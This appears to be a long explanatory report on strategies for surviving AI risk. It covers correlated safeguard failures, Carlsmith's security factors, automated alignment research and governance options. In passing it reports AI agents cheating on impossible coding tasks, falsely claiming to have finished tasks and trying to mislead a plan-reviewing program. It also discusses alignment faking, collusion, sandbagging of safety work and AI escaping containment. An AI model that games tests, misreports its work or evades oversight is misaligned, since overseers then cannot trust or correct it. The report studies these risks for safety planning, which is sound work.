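The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Engineers call the use of several safeguards defence in depth. It works well only if the safeguards fail for different reasons.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance of an intense race to build powerful AI. In a race, each survival story fails 80 per cent of the time, because companies spend more on capabilities, governments refuse to ban anything and safety researchers have to hurry. Without a race, each fails 20 per cent of the time. Every story then has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, and multiplying the four gives 6.25 per cent. But the real risk is:

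0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

The risk is more than three times as high because, if one story fails, a race is more likely, and a race makes the other stories more likely to fail. The chance that the second story fails rises from 50 to 68 per cent once the first has failed. With all the earlier stories having failed, the chance is 76 per cent for the third and 79 per cent for the fourth. The calculation should use these conditional probabilities. The example also shows the value of acting on a shared cause, since halving the chance of a race would halve the risk without any direct work on the four stories.

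Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that oversight may depend on alignment. People will probably use AI to supervise powerful AI, which won't help if nobody can make the supervisor trustworthy. If half of oversight's 50 per cent chance of success relies on aligned AI, oversight succeeds only 25 per cent of the time when alignment fails, and the moderate optimist's total risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. If some methods of oversight also rely on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4 per cent.

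The formula can account for this because it already includes the chance that oversight fails after alignment has failed. Grossi has shown that 50 per cent may be far too generous an estimate of that chance, but his figures are also arbitrary, since he assumes that each kind of oversight is equally likely to work.

He also argues that trying one safeguard can weaken another. If a ban cuts off money for AI research but somebody builds a powerful AI anyway, people may understand it less well than they would have without the ban. He suspects something like this happened to nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that could have produced safer reactors. A ban that allows safety research to continue would avoid much of this problem.

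### Choosing safety methods that fail for different reasons

The same reasoning applies within alignment research. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they all fail 10 per cent of the time, and using ten is no safer than using one.

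A less reliable technique can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a company's main method fails 10 per cent of the time. One possible backup also fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but it fails in half the cases where the main method does. Another fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the main method. Both methods would fail together 5 per cent of the time with the first backup, but only 3 per cent of the time with the second.

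Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in ability or AIs that pretend to be aligned. They judged reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two other techniques fit easily into current training: feedback from AI instead of people, and supervision of a strong AI by a weaker one. They judged both vulnerable to the same five conditions and also to collusion between AIs. A company that uses all three techniques may be much less safe than it looks, because the same five conditions could defeat them all.

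Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only one of the conditions, that an AI learns to behave well in training but badly elsewhere, clearly threatens both techniques. Nobody has shown that the two work together in a leading model. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is sometimes inconsistent. In their table they rate one technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The ratings are mainly useful as a list of questions for funders to ask applicants.

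### What each story recommends

If a technical plateau is coming, people don't need to act to prevent extinction and can concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation. If survival depends on alignment, there is reason to do technical research, and Cappelen and colleagues also suggest treating AIs well and perhaps giving them rights, so that they have less reason to fight people. If survival depends on oversight, there is reason to develop tools for detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

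A donor should back the story whose chance of failure costs least to cut by a given proportion, which may not be the likeliest story. Cutting any story's chance of failure by a tenth cuts the total risk by a tenth, as long as the other stories' chances of failure stay the same. The best choice therefore depends on tractability.

Making one story more likely reduces the total risk most for someone who expects the other stories to fail. For example, adding one percentage point to the chance that alignment succeeds lowers the total risk by 0.73 points for the pessimist, 0.125 for the moderate optimist and 0.001 for the strong optimist.

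### Should people use accidents to win a ban?

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the likeliest routes to a ban, because they could persuade people that the danger is real and give governments an obvious moment to act together. Preventing an accident can therefore remove a chance to get a ban. In their invented example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend that some people work on "accident leveraging", or making it more likely that any accident leads to a ban.

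For this to work, an accident must be large enough to alarm people, clearly the fault of AI, and hard to dismiss as a flaw that engineers can fix. The airship industry never recovered from the Hindenburg disaster, but more than a million people die in car accidents every year and nobody has banned cars. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 led to tighter controls but not a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also fear there may be no useful warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was too strong to stop. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the accident's victims merely as a means.

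Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered these critics and two others in December 2025. They said they had never proposed causing accidents or allowing them, only responding to them more effectively. This position is sensible, but it does not fit everything in their original paper, where they wrote that supporters of accident leveraging might prefer to make companies liable after an accident rather than require licences beforehand, partly because liability would prevent fewer accidents. A government can avoid the moral problem by trying to prevent every accident while preparing an investigation and draft laws in case one happens.

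Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger over lost jobs to build support for a ban. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault, and trade unions could campaign in many countries at once. But slow job losses might not provoke enough anger, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that supporters of a ban may need to let automation speed up, or even encourage it. They admit that this could strengthen support for authoritarian leaders, raise the risk of war and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

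Cappelen and colleagues replied that protests over automation have usually delayed machines rather than stopped them, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder it is to give up. Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that the campaign could collapse if the public found out that some campaigners were speeding up automation while others organised the workers it harmed.

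### Are there survival stories missing?

In his reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung argues that the method tends to exaggerate the risk because it can miss ways to survive. For instance, many superhuman AIs, none under human control, might stop one another from taking over. This would not be oversight in any ordinary sense, since people would not be doing the stopping.

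Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success when the others failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent. But they warned that the AIs might fight rather than bargain, and that humanity might not survive the fighting.

There is no good way to choose a probability for an extra story that covers everything nobody has thought of. Grossi calculates that adding one unknown story with a 50 per cent chance of success halves the moderate optimist's risk, while adding four such stories reduces it to 0.4 per cent.

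Dung suggests also estimating the risk from the other direction, by adding up the chances of particular catastrophes. That total will tend to be too low, because some catastrophes will be missing from the list. The two methods then give an upper and a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their estimate was an upper limit, but doubted that it was much too high. Either limit can still be badly wrong if its input probabilities are wrong.

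Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, thinks Cappelen and colleagues make alignment look too unlikely. He notes that countries have conflicting goals and seek power but do not usually try to wipe each other out. An AI might likewise want some power without wanting enough of it to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries restrain one another partly through fear of retaliation, which might not deter a superintelligence. They added that they had argued only that alignment could well fail. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise alignment's chances from 50 to 70 per cent, the total risk would fall to 3.75 per cent, which is still far from negligible.

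Vredenburgh makes the opposite criticism, that a technical plateau might not save humanity. Banks can cause a financial crisis by gradually weaking the whole system, even if no single bank is all-powerful. Widespread use of ordinary AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in the same way until a shock brought them down. Cappelen and colleagues replied that AI able to destroy humanity slowly would count as extremely powerful, so this would not be a plateau by their definition. Their calculation then still holds, but a technical plateau becomes less likely because progress would have to stop sooner.

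### Fault trees, and paths that must all be blocked

Engineers in the nuclear industry use fault trees to study accidents. A fault tree puts the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

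- self-improvement can lead to superintelligence;
- somebody builds an AI that can start the process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

They then added five interventions to the tree: boards that review risky research, safety research, improving human abilities, confining AIs, and using some AIs to restrain others. They attached each intervention to the events it could affect, which makes its limits easier to see. Improving human abilities, for example, might help people keep up with an AI that advances slowly, but the tree does not connect it to a fast takeoff.

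Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities, and where they could not tell which gate was right they wrote "AND/OR?". If two safety measures each independently fail half the time, an AND gate gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster and an OR gate gives 75 per cent. The two gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but then explain it as a case where both must happen.

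Humanity has to block all five categories of catastrophe that Critch and Tsimerman list, which range from unintended killing to deliberate killing by an AI. In their example of an unintended catastrophe, machines come to dominate the economy and cover farmland with solar panels, and people starve. In their example involving states, drone armies with automatic rules for retaliation turn a small border violation into a world war.

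This picture is consistent with the survival stories, though the two may seem to conflict. Any one survival story would be enough to save humanity, but humanity needs protection against all five categories because each is a separate way to die. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of blocking each one, it would have only a 77 per cent chance of blocking all five.

The two pictures are compatible because each path to catastrophe can have several safeguards, and one safeguard can protect against several paths. A strong enough technical plateau would protect against all five paths, while making AI obey its users might protect only against an AI choosing on its own to kill people.

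Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are only two paths. Two safeguards protect against a hostile AI and fail together 6 per cent of the time. One safeguard protects against terrorists and fails 10 per cent of the time. The total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.90, or 15.4 per cent. A new safeguard that works half the time would lower it to 12.7 per cent if it protected against the AI, and to 10.7 per cent if against terrorists. New safeguards should go first to the path where the existing ones are most likely to fail.

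Applying this rule requires real figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for prioritizing safety measures.

### What this means for the five sample options

| Option | Survival story it supports | Main way it could fail along with others |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment, and oversight that relies on AI | All the methods share a weakness |
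| Verified international slowdown | A ban, if it becomes permanent; otherwise alignment and oversight | Rivalry between countries also weakens safety work |
| Defensive technology | None directly, but it blocks some paths to catastrophe | A superintelligence overwhelms every defence |
| Training new researchers | Depends on what they work on | They all learn the same methods |
| Methods for checking compliance | A ban, and oversight of companies' systems | Governments refuse to let inspectors in |

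A slowdown is more valuable than its place among the four stories suggests. Few people expect a ban to last for thousands of years, but a few years' delay could help both alignment and oversight. If it raised each one's chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 to 4 per cent. An alignment programme that raised only alignment's chance by the same amount would lower the risk to 5 per cent. A slowdown could also ease the race that makes all the stories more likely to fail.

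The foundation should therefore put some of its $100 million into checking compliance, which a lasting slowdown needs. Within alignment research, it should favour methods that would still work when RLHF does not. It should also keep some money for defences against terrorists, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, because terrorists could still misuse obedient AI, or today's models if a slowdown left them in use. The government could spend part of its year setting up an independent body to investigate AI accidents, so that ministers would quickly know whether a company could fix the cause or other companies' systems shared it.

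## Balancing safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examined what people would have to get better at to avoid losing control of AI. He counted two outcomes as acceptable. In a "victory", people stay in control and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. In a "costly non-failure", they stay in control but give up some of those benefits, for instance by never building superintelligence.

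Carlsmith separated the difficulty of the problem from people's ability to deal with it. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that determine how hard AI is to control, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce AIs that secretly work against their developers. People can't change these facts and don't yet know them all. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles for which civilisation would reach one of the two acceptable results, and people can widen that range.

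To get the overall chance of success, multiply the probability of each problem profile by the chance of success on it, then add up the results. With these invented figures, it is 54.5 per cent:

| Problem profile | Probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% |
| Very hard | 20% | 5% |

Ten more percentage points of success on the moderate problem would add 5 points to the total, while ten more on the very hard one would add 2. Carlsmith therefore advised people to look for the most valuable improvement rather than a guarantee that covers every case. Someone who insists on provably safe AI, for example, may neglect easier methods that would probably be enough. But he thought the problem might well be extremely hard, and it disturbed him that so many plans would not help if it is.

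### Three security factors

Carlsmith named three "security factors" that make up most of this competence:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. It includes alignment research, limits on what an AI is able to do, and defences that make the rest of the world harder for a rogue AI to attack.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a step in AI development would be, through tests, forecasts and structured arguments that a system is safe.
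- **Capability restraint** is the ability to slow, pause or redirect development when safety requires it, whether through a company's own caution, an agreement or a law.

In Carlsmith's model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compared this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch, and restraint is standing still until the way is clear.

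A small calculation shows how weakness in one factor wastes strength in another. Suppose a company is about to train a new model, and *s* is the chance that its safety methods are good enough. If they are not, the company avoids disaster only if its tests reveal the problem, with probability *e*, and it then holds back, with probability *r*. Its chance of avoiding disaster is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e* × *r*

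| Safety methods good enough (*s*) | Tests reveal the problem (*e*) | Company holds back (*r*) | Disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

A cautious company with poor tests is as unsafe here as a reckless one with excellent tests. If testing finds only 20 per cent of problems, raising *r* from 90 to 100 per cent adds 1 percentage point of safety, while raising *e* from 20 to 30 per cent adds 4.5. The difference compounds, so over three such models the company with good tests and good restraint has a 74 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 21 per cent for the company with poor tests.

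The calculation leaves out rivals, whose mistakes or haste can undo one company's precautions. But Carlsmith pointed out that companies can strengthen one another's security factors by sharing safety research and tests, and that the same laws can restrain all of them.

A commenter on *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith's next essay in the series, doubted that the frontier and the safety range are separate enough to be worth distinguishing. RLHF, for example, probably moved both. Carlsmith agreed that the two are not independent but preferred to keep the model simple. A donor can account for this by estimating how far each project would move both.

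### Waystations

Few people can plan the whole route from today's AI to safe superintelligence. Carlsmith suggested aiming for "waystations", which are intermediate goals that would make the rest of the route much easier. His examples include:

- a global pause on the most advanced AI;
- AI systems that can do alignment research;
- much better ways to read a model's internal workings, or to prove mathematically that it is safe;
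- a powerful international coalition that takes the risk seriously;
- human minds enhanced by biology or copied into computers.

A waystation, such as a pause in AI development, is useful only if someone knows what should come next. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a pause, followed by the development of enhanced humans who could solve alignment. Advocates of this plan expect enhanced humans to be safer than AI because they would start with human motives. Carlsmith was less sure, arguing that people feel safe around one another largely because no individual can overpower everyone else, and that a copied mind running at high speed might be able to.

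The waystation he found most interesting was the automated alignment researcher, an AI that can carry out alignment research with little human help.

### Using AI labour for safety

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith described two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is already safe to strengthen the three security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI to strengthen those factors further. He argued that people must either keep the safety loop ahead of the capabilities loop or restrain the capabilities loop.

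AI labour could help with every factor. It could run alignment experiments (safety progress), design tests and forecast dangers (risk evaluation), and help countries negotiate and monitor agreements (capability restraint). But Carlsmith doubted that AI labour would do much for a global pause if political will is missing rather than technology.

The best time for this work is what he called the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. To benefit from this period, developers have to reach it, stay in it as long as they can, get the AI to do useful work, and devote enough computing power and staff to that work. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, can lengthen the period by raising the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous.

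If people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, the sweet spot is a good time to use it, for much the same reason that Bostrom favoured a pause once AGI exists. But Carlsmith also noted that restraint might be more like a skill that gets easier with practice. He thought people were right to distrust anyone who races to the edge of danger and promises to stop at the last moment.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

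In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI can already do. They chose ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. The agents read earlier research, wrote up each idea before trying it, trained the model for about half an hour and shared their scores. A separate program rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

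Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure hidden to check that the agents had not merely learned to pass particular tests. The top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in all ten hidden tests, and the methods they chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. Still, the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

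Carlsmith's safety loop depends on an AI helping to align a more capable successor. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Anthropic employs Kirchner and supported Chen through a fellowship, so a replication by an outside group would be useful.

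These are good results on problems that people had already defined and learned to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied an earlier step, creating new benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own. The most likely explanation is that the agents in their study already had a score to improve. AI can now do a lot of alignment research once someone has built a good test, but it helps much less with building one.

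### Can people check the work?

Two of Carlsmith's most serious worries about AI labour concerned safety research. An honest AI might produce mistaken research that looks convincing because people cannot judge it well enough. A power-seeking AI might deliberately do worse work on safety than on capabilities.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that honest mistakes could be enough to cause a catastrophe. They examined a plan to use each generation of AI to help show that the next is safe. Under this plan, somebody has to decide what a model's good behaviour in tests implies about its behaviour when it has real power, and how much confidence to draw from many studies that share the same assumptions. These decisions can't be checked against known correct answers, and human judgement about them is often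 poor.

They gave several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not make, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Later work may rest on arguments that nobody can follow. In most sciences, further experiments eventually expose an error, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may not get another chance.

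AI agents already show signs of dishonest work. Bowkis and colleagues cited company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks 29 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, but nobody knows how much their monitor missed. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the program reviewing its plan. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at locating such tricks in research, so relying on one agent to inspect another is risky.

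Carlsmith took both worries seriously but did not think they justified giving up on AI labour before trying hard to use it. He argued that long global pauses are difficult to achieve, so anyone who wants to rely only on pauses or human researchers needs a strong argument. He considered alternatives in *Can we safely automate alignment research* and thought it unwise to count on any of them.

That is a good argument for trying, but it does not solve the problem of checking. Suppose handing safety research to AI raises the chance that a company's safety methods are good enough from 50 to 60 per cent, but also produces so much persuasive evidence that the chance of noticing a failure falls from 90 to 50 per cent. If the company holds back 90 per cent of the time when it notices a failure, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90.5 to 78 per cent. A developer that hands over safety research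 should therefore also assign more people to try to prove the results wrong.

### Will AI speed up capabilities more than safety?

Capability research has an advantage over safety research because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Safety experiments may also get slower. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, whereas some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days.

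METR's finding that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace shows that the capabilities loop has begun, but not that it will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) split the loop into steps and became much more confident that better AI adds a great deal of research labour. He changed his mind only slightly about whether that labour can keep speeding up research without more computing power for experiments. A shortage of computing power could therefore still slow the loop.

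Carlsmith largely accepted this objection. If capability research can use AI labour but safety research cannot, he expected disaster on the harder problem profiles unless people showed a great deal of restraint. He proposed deliberately directing AI labour towards safety. This requires companies to give up computing power that could improve their products, and he listed inadequate investment among his main practical concerns.

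The useful period could also be very short, or AI could become dangerous before it became useful enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous once it can handle tasks 16 times as long as it could when it first became useful for safety. Task length would have to double four times, which would take about 14 months at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Halving the pace of progress would extend the period to about 29 months, and doubling the pace would shorten it to about 7.

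AI seems to have reached the sweet spot for well-defined alignment research. Claude Opus 4.8 could do the work, and even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near able to disempower humanity. Carlsmith recognised that each security factor might have its own sweet spot, and AI has apparently not yet reached the one for designing tests. If it gets there much later, people will have to write most of the tests used to judge increasingly powerful systems.

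Once AI could disempower humanity, people would have to rely on it choosing not to. Carlsmith called this the "spicy zone". He thought AI labour could still help there, but only if researchers had made real progress on controlling AI's motivations.

### Why the risk is hard to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models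 now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy to measure models' time horizons. It considered any measurement above 16 hours on them unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's best estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, going from the lower bound to the upper would take about 13 months.

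The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. This is a problem for a company that has promised to stop at a certain level of ability, because it can be fairly sure how fast it is approaching that level without being sure whether it has already passed it.

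Tasks that need judgement are even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these weaknesses may not last.

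Public evidence can overstate or understate AI capabilities. Naam found that extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 times the ones Google measured in its own work, an even larger gap than the one at OpenAI. But companies have stronger models that they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up much apart from one jump, but that the data on Anthropic's internal models made this argument untenable.

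Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information from the assessment because the information could help other developers move faster. If that is true, publishing it would improve risk evaluation but make restraint harder. Publication would also leave some questions unresolved, since METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A time horizon measures only an AI's abilities, so it doesn't indicate whether the AI would use them against people.

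### Dividing effort among the five sample options

| Option | Factor it mainly strengthens | What could waste it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Safety progress | Tests too weak to show whether the methods work |
| Verified international slowdown | Capability restraint | Nobody uses the extra time for safety work |
| Defensive technology | Safety progress, by leaving a rogue AI fewer options | AI advances beyond what the defences can stop |
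| Training new researchers | Whichever factor they work on | Graduates choose work that AI can already do |
| Methods for checking compliance | Capability restraint, and risk evaluation across companies | Inspectors find violations and governments do nothing |

None of the five is mainly about risk evaluation, which looks like the weakest factor in 2026. The foundation should therefore spend some of its alignment budget on designing tests and some of its training budget on people who can design them. A good new test also gives automated researchers a target, so cheap AI labour can contribute to safety progress. The foundation should pay for several tests of each failure and keep some of them secret, because Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not work more generally.

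Beyond that, the answer depends on weights Carlsmith did not supply. Suppose two donors both think that tests reveal a problem half the time and that companies then hold back half the time. The optimist thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that safety methods are good enough, and the pessimist thinks the chance is 10 per cent. By the formula above, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.75 points of safety to each donor. Raising the chance that companies hold back by one point is worth 0.1 points to the optimist and 0.45 to the pessimist. The optimist should therefore fund restraint only if a point of it costs less than about an eighth as much as a point of safety progress, while the pessimist should fund it if it costs less than three-fifths as much. Neither donor can look up these costs, and they would still have to settle their disagreement about the problem profile.

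Unlike the foundation, the government can use legal powers to obtain evidence for evaluating risk. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that the US Congress do this to get the evidence Anthropic withheld. Officials could study it in confidence, without giving it to Anthropic's rivals, and a minister could order the review quickly.

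## Choosing a governance strategy by alignment difficulty and timelines

The right AI policy depends on how hard AI is to align. If alignment is easy, a government can let several companies build advanced AI under sensible rules. If it is nearly impossible, a country that wins the race to superintelligence is destroyed along with the countries that lose. Timelines also matter, because a treaty may take longer to negotiate than advanced AI takes to build.

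### Theories of victory

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, argued that people working on AI governance should decide what success would look like, as well as which disasters to avoid. It used the military term "theory of victory" to mean a desired end state and a way to reach it. It compared defining success to learning chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one good arrangement of pieces than to memorise every trap.

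The end state in a theory of victory should be secure, meaning that the expected time before an AI catastrophe is hundreds or thousands of years. It should also keep humanity's options open. A stable worldwide dictatorship might be secure, but it would leave people no way to correct its mistakes. The route to the end state should be plausible and guide people's actions. A technical plateau can therefore be a survival story but not a theory of victory, because nobody can act on the hope that an unforeseen technical barrier will appear.

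Convergence Analysis also wanted a theory of victory to work across different timelines, takeoff speeds and levels of alignment difficulty. A single plan will rarely do that, so in practice the theory will be a set of conditional plans, such as "if alignment looks hard, pursue a moratorium".

The standard for security is almost as strict as the one for the survival stories, so a treaty that lasted 50 years would not meet it, even if those years were useful. According to Convergence Analysis, nuclear deterrence doesn't meet it either, because deterrence depends on leaders behaving rationally.

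### Three strategies

Most proposals for governing advanced AI follow one of three strategies:

- Cooperative development lets several developers build advanced AI under national and international rules. They use the systems they can trust to build defences before dangerous AI spreads.
- Strategic advantage means that the United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its leading AI projects and tries to build aligned AI first. It then uses its lead to stop dangerous projects elsewhere.
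- A global moratorium stops development above some level of capability, mainly through limits on chips and large training runs. Countries resume once they know how to do so safely.

Cooperative development aims for an end state in which defence stays ahead of attack, while strategic advantage aims for one in which a single power is strong enough to enforce safety. Convergence Analysis calls such a power an "AI leviathan". A moratorium can be an end state if it lasts, or a way to gain time for one of the other strategies.

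A similar choice arose in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it use this temporary superiority to make other countries disarm, even if that took one or two short wars. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war because he expected even a victory to leave Western Europe in ruins. He wanted a world government instead. The case for strategic advantage is weaker for AI in one important respect, because AI, unlike a bomb, could develop aims of its own. AI models are also much easier to copy or steal than nuclear weapons.

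### How difficulty and timelines change the choice

The table gives rough judgements about which strategy suits each situation. "Timeline" here means the time until AI can do any economically or scientifically important job that a person can do remotely.

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods such as RLHF are enough | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if only a year or two remains | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
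| Moderate: methods that are still experimental are enough | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard: only fundamentally new methods could work, if any can | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Cooperation works better when there is more time, because laws and defences spread slowly. An attacker needs only one working weapon, but millions of organisations have to install better security. If AI arrives within five years, dangerous systems may spread before the defences do, even if alignment is easy. A central project could keep those systems out of terrorists' hands. If AI is only a year or two away, a moratorium becomes more attractive, because society would have almost no time to prepare for misuse or for AI's effect on relations between countries.

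Moderate difficulty strengthens the case for a central project in another way. Regulators would struggle to write and enforce an alignment standard because nobody can measure alignment well, whereas a single project could put as much effort into alignment as its leaders wanted. But its leaders would feel pressure to cut that effort if a rival came close.

If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first, because nobody can control it. Racing then makes no sense unless timelines are longer than 20 years, which leaves room for a new and safer kind of AI. An early moratorium might use up political support long before it is needed, and an early national project could start an arms race without producing a lasting lead.

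The table assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the person choosing starts out indifferent between them. Neither is realistic. Cooperative development is the easiest to put into effect, since governments already have safety institutes, reporting rules and international summits. Strategic advantage comes next, because the United States already restricts chip exports and has plenty of experience of military projects. A moratorium needs the most cooperation. (AI 2040 and Ryan Greenblatt's plans start from the amount of political will available instead.)

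Strategic advantage creates the greatest risk of its own, because it can provoke a war and concentrates power in a project whose failure could be fatal for everyone. A moratorium delays medical and economic benefits. If it restrains only the most careful developers, it can be worse than no moratorium, because reckless ones catch up. Cooperative development has the fewest dangers of its own, but it may be too weak.

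Some of these choices are also hard to reverse. A government that begins with cooperation can later tighten its rules into a moratorium or start a national project. Once it has started an arms race, its rivals have little reason to trust an offer to stop. Countries can move from a moratorium back to cooperative development, but they risk the sudden jump in AI that Bostrom feared would follow a pause. An uncertain government therefore has some reason to begin with cooperation, as long as it has time to change course. It would have that time in many cases under Ord's broad timelines, but not under the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues.

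### MIRI's four scenarios

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a much firmer conclusion. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- In "off switch and halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them.
- In a US national project, the government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide.
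- In the light-touch scenario, companies make most of the decisions and governments interfere little, much as they do now.
- Under a threat of sabotage, countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to damage any project that gets too far ahead.

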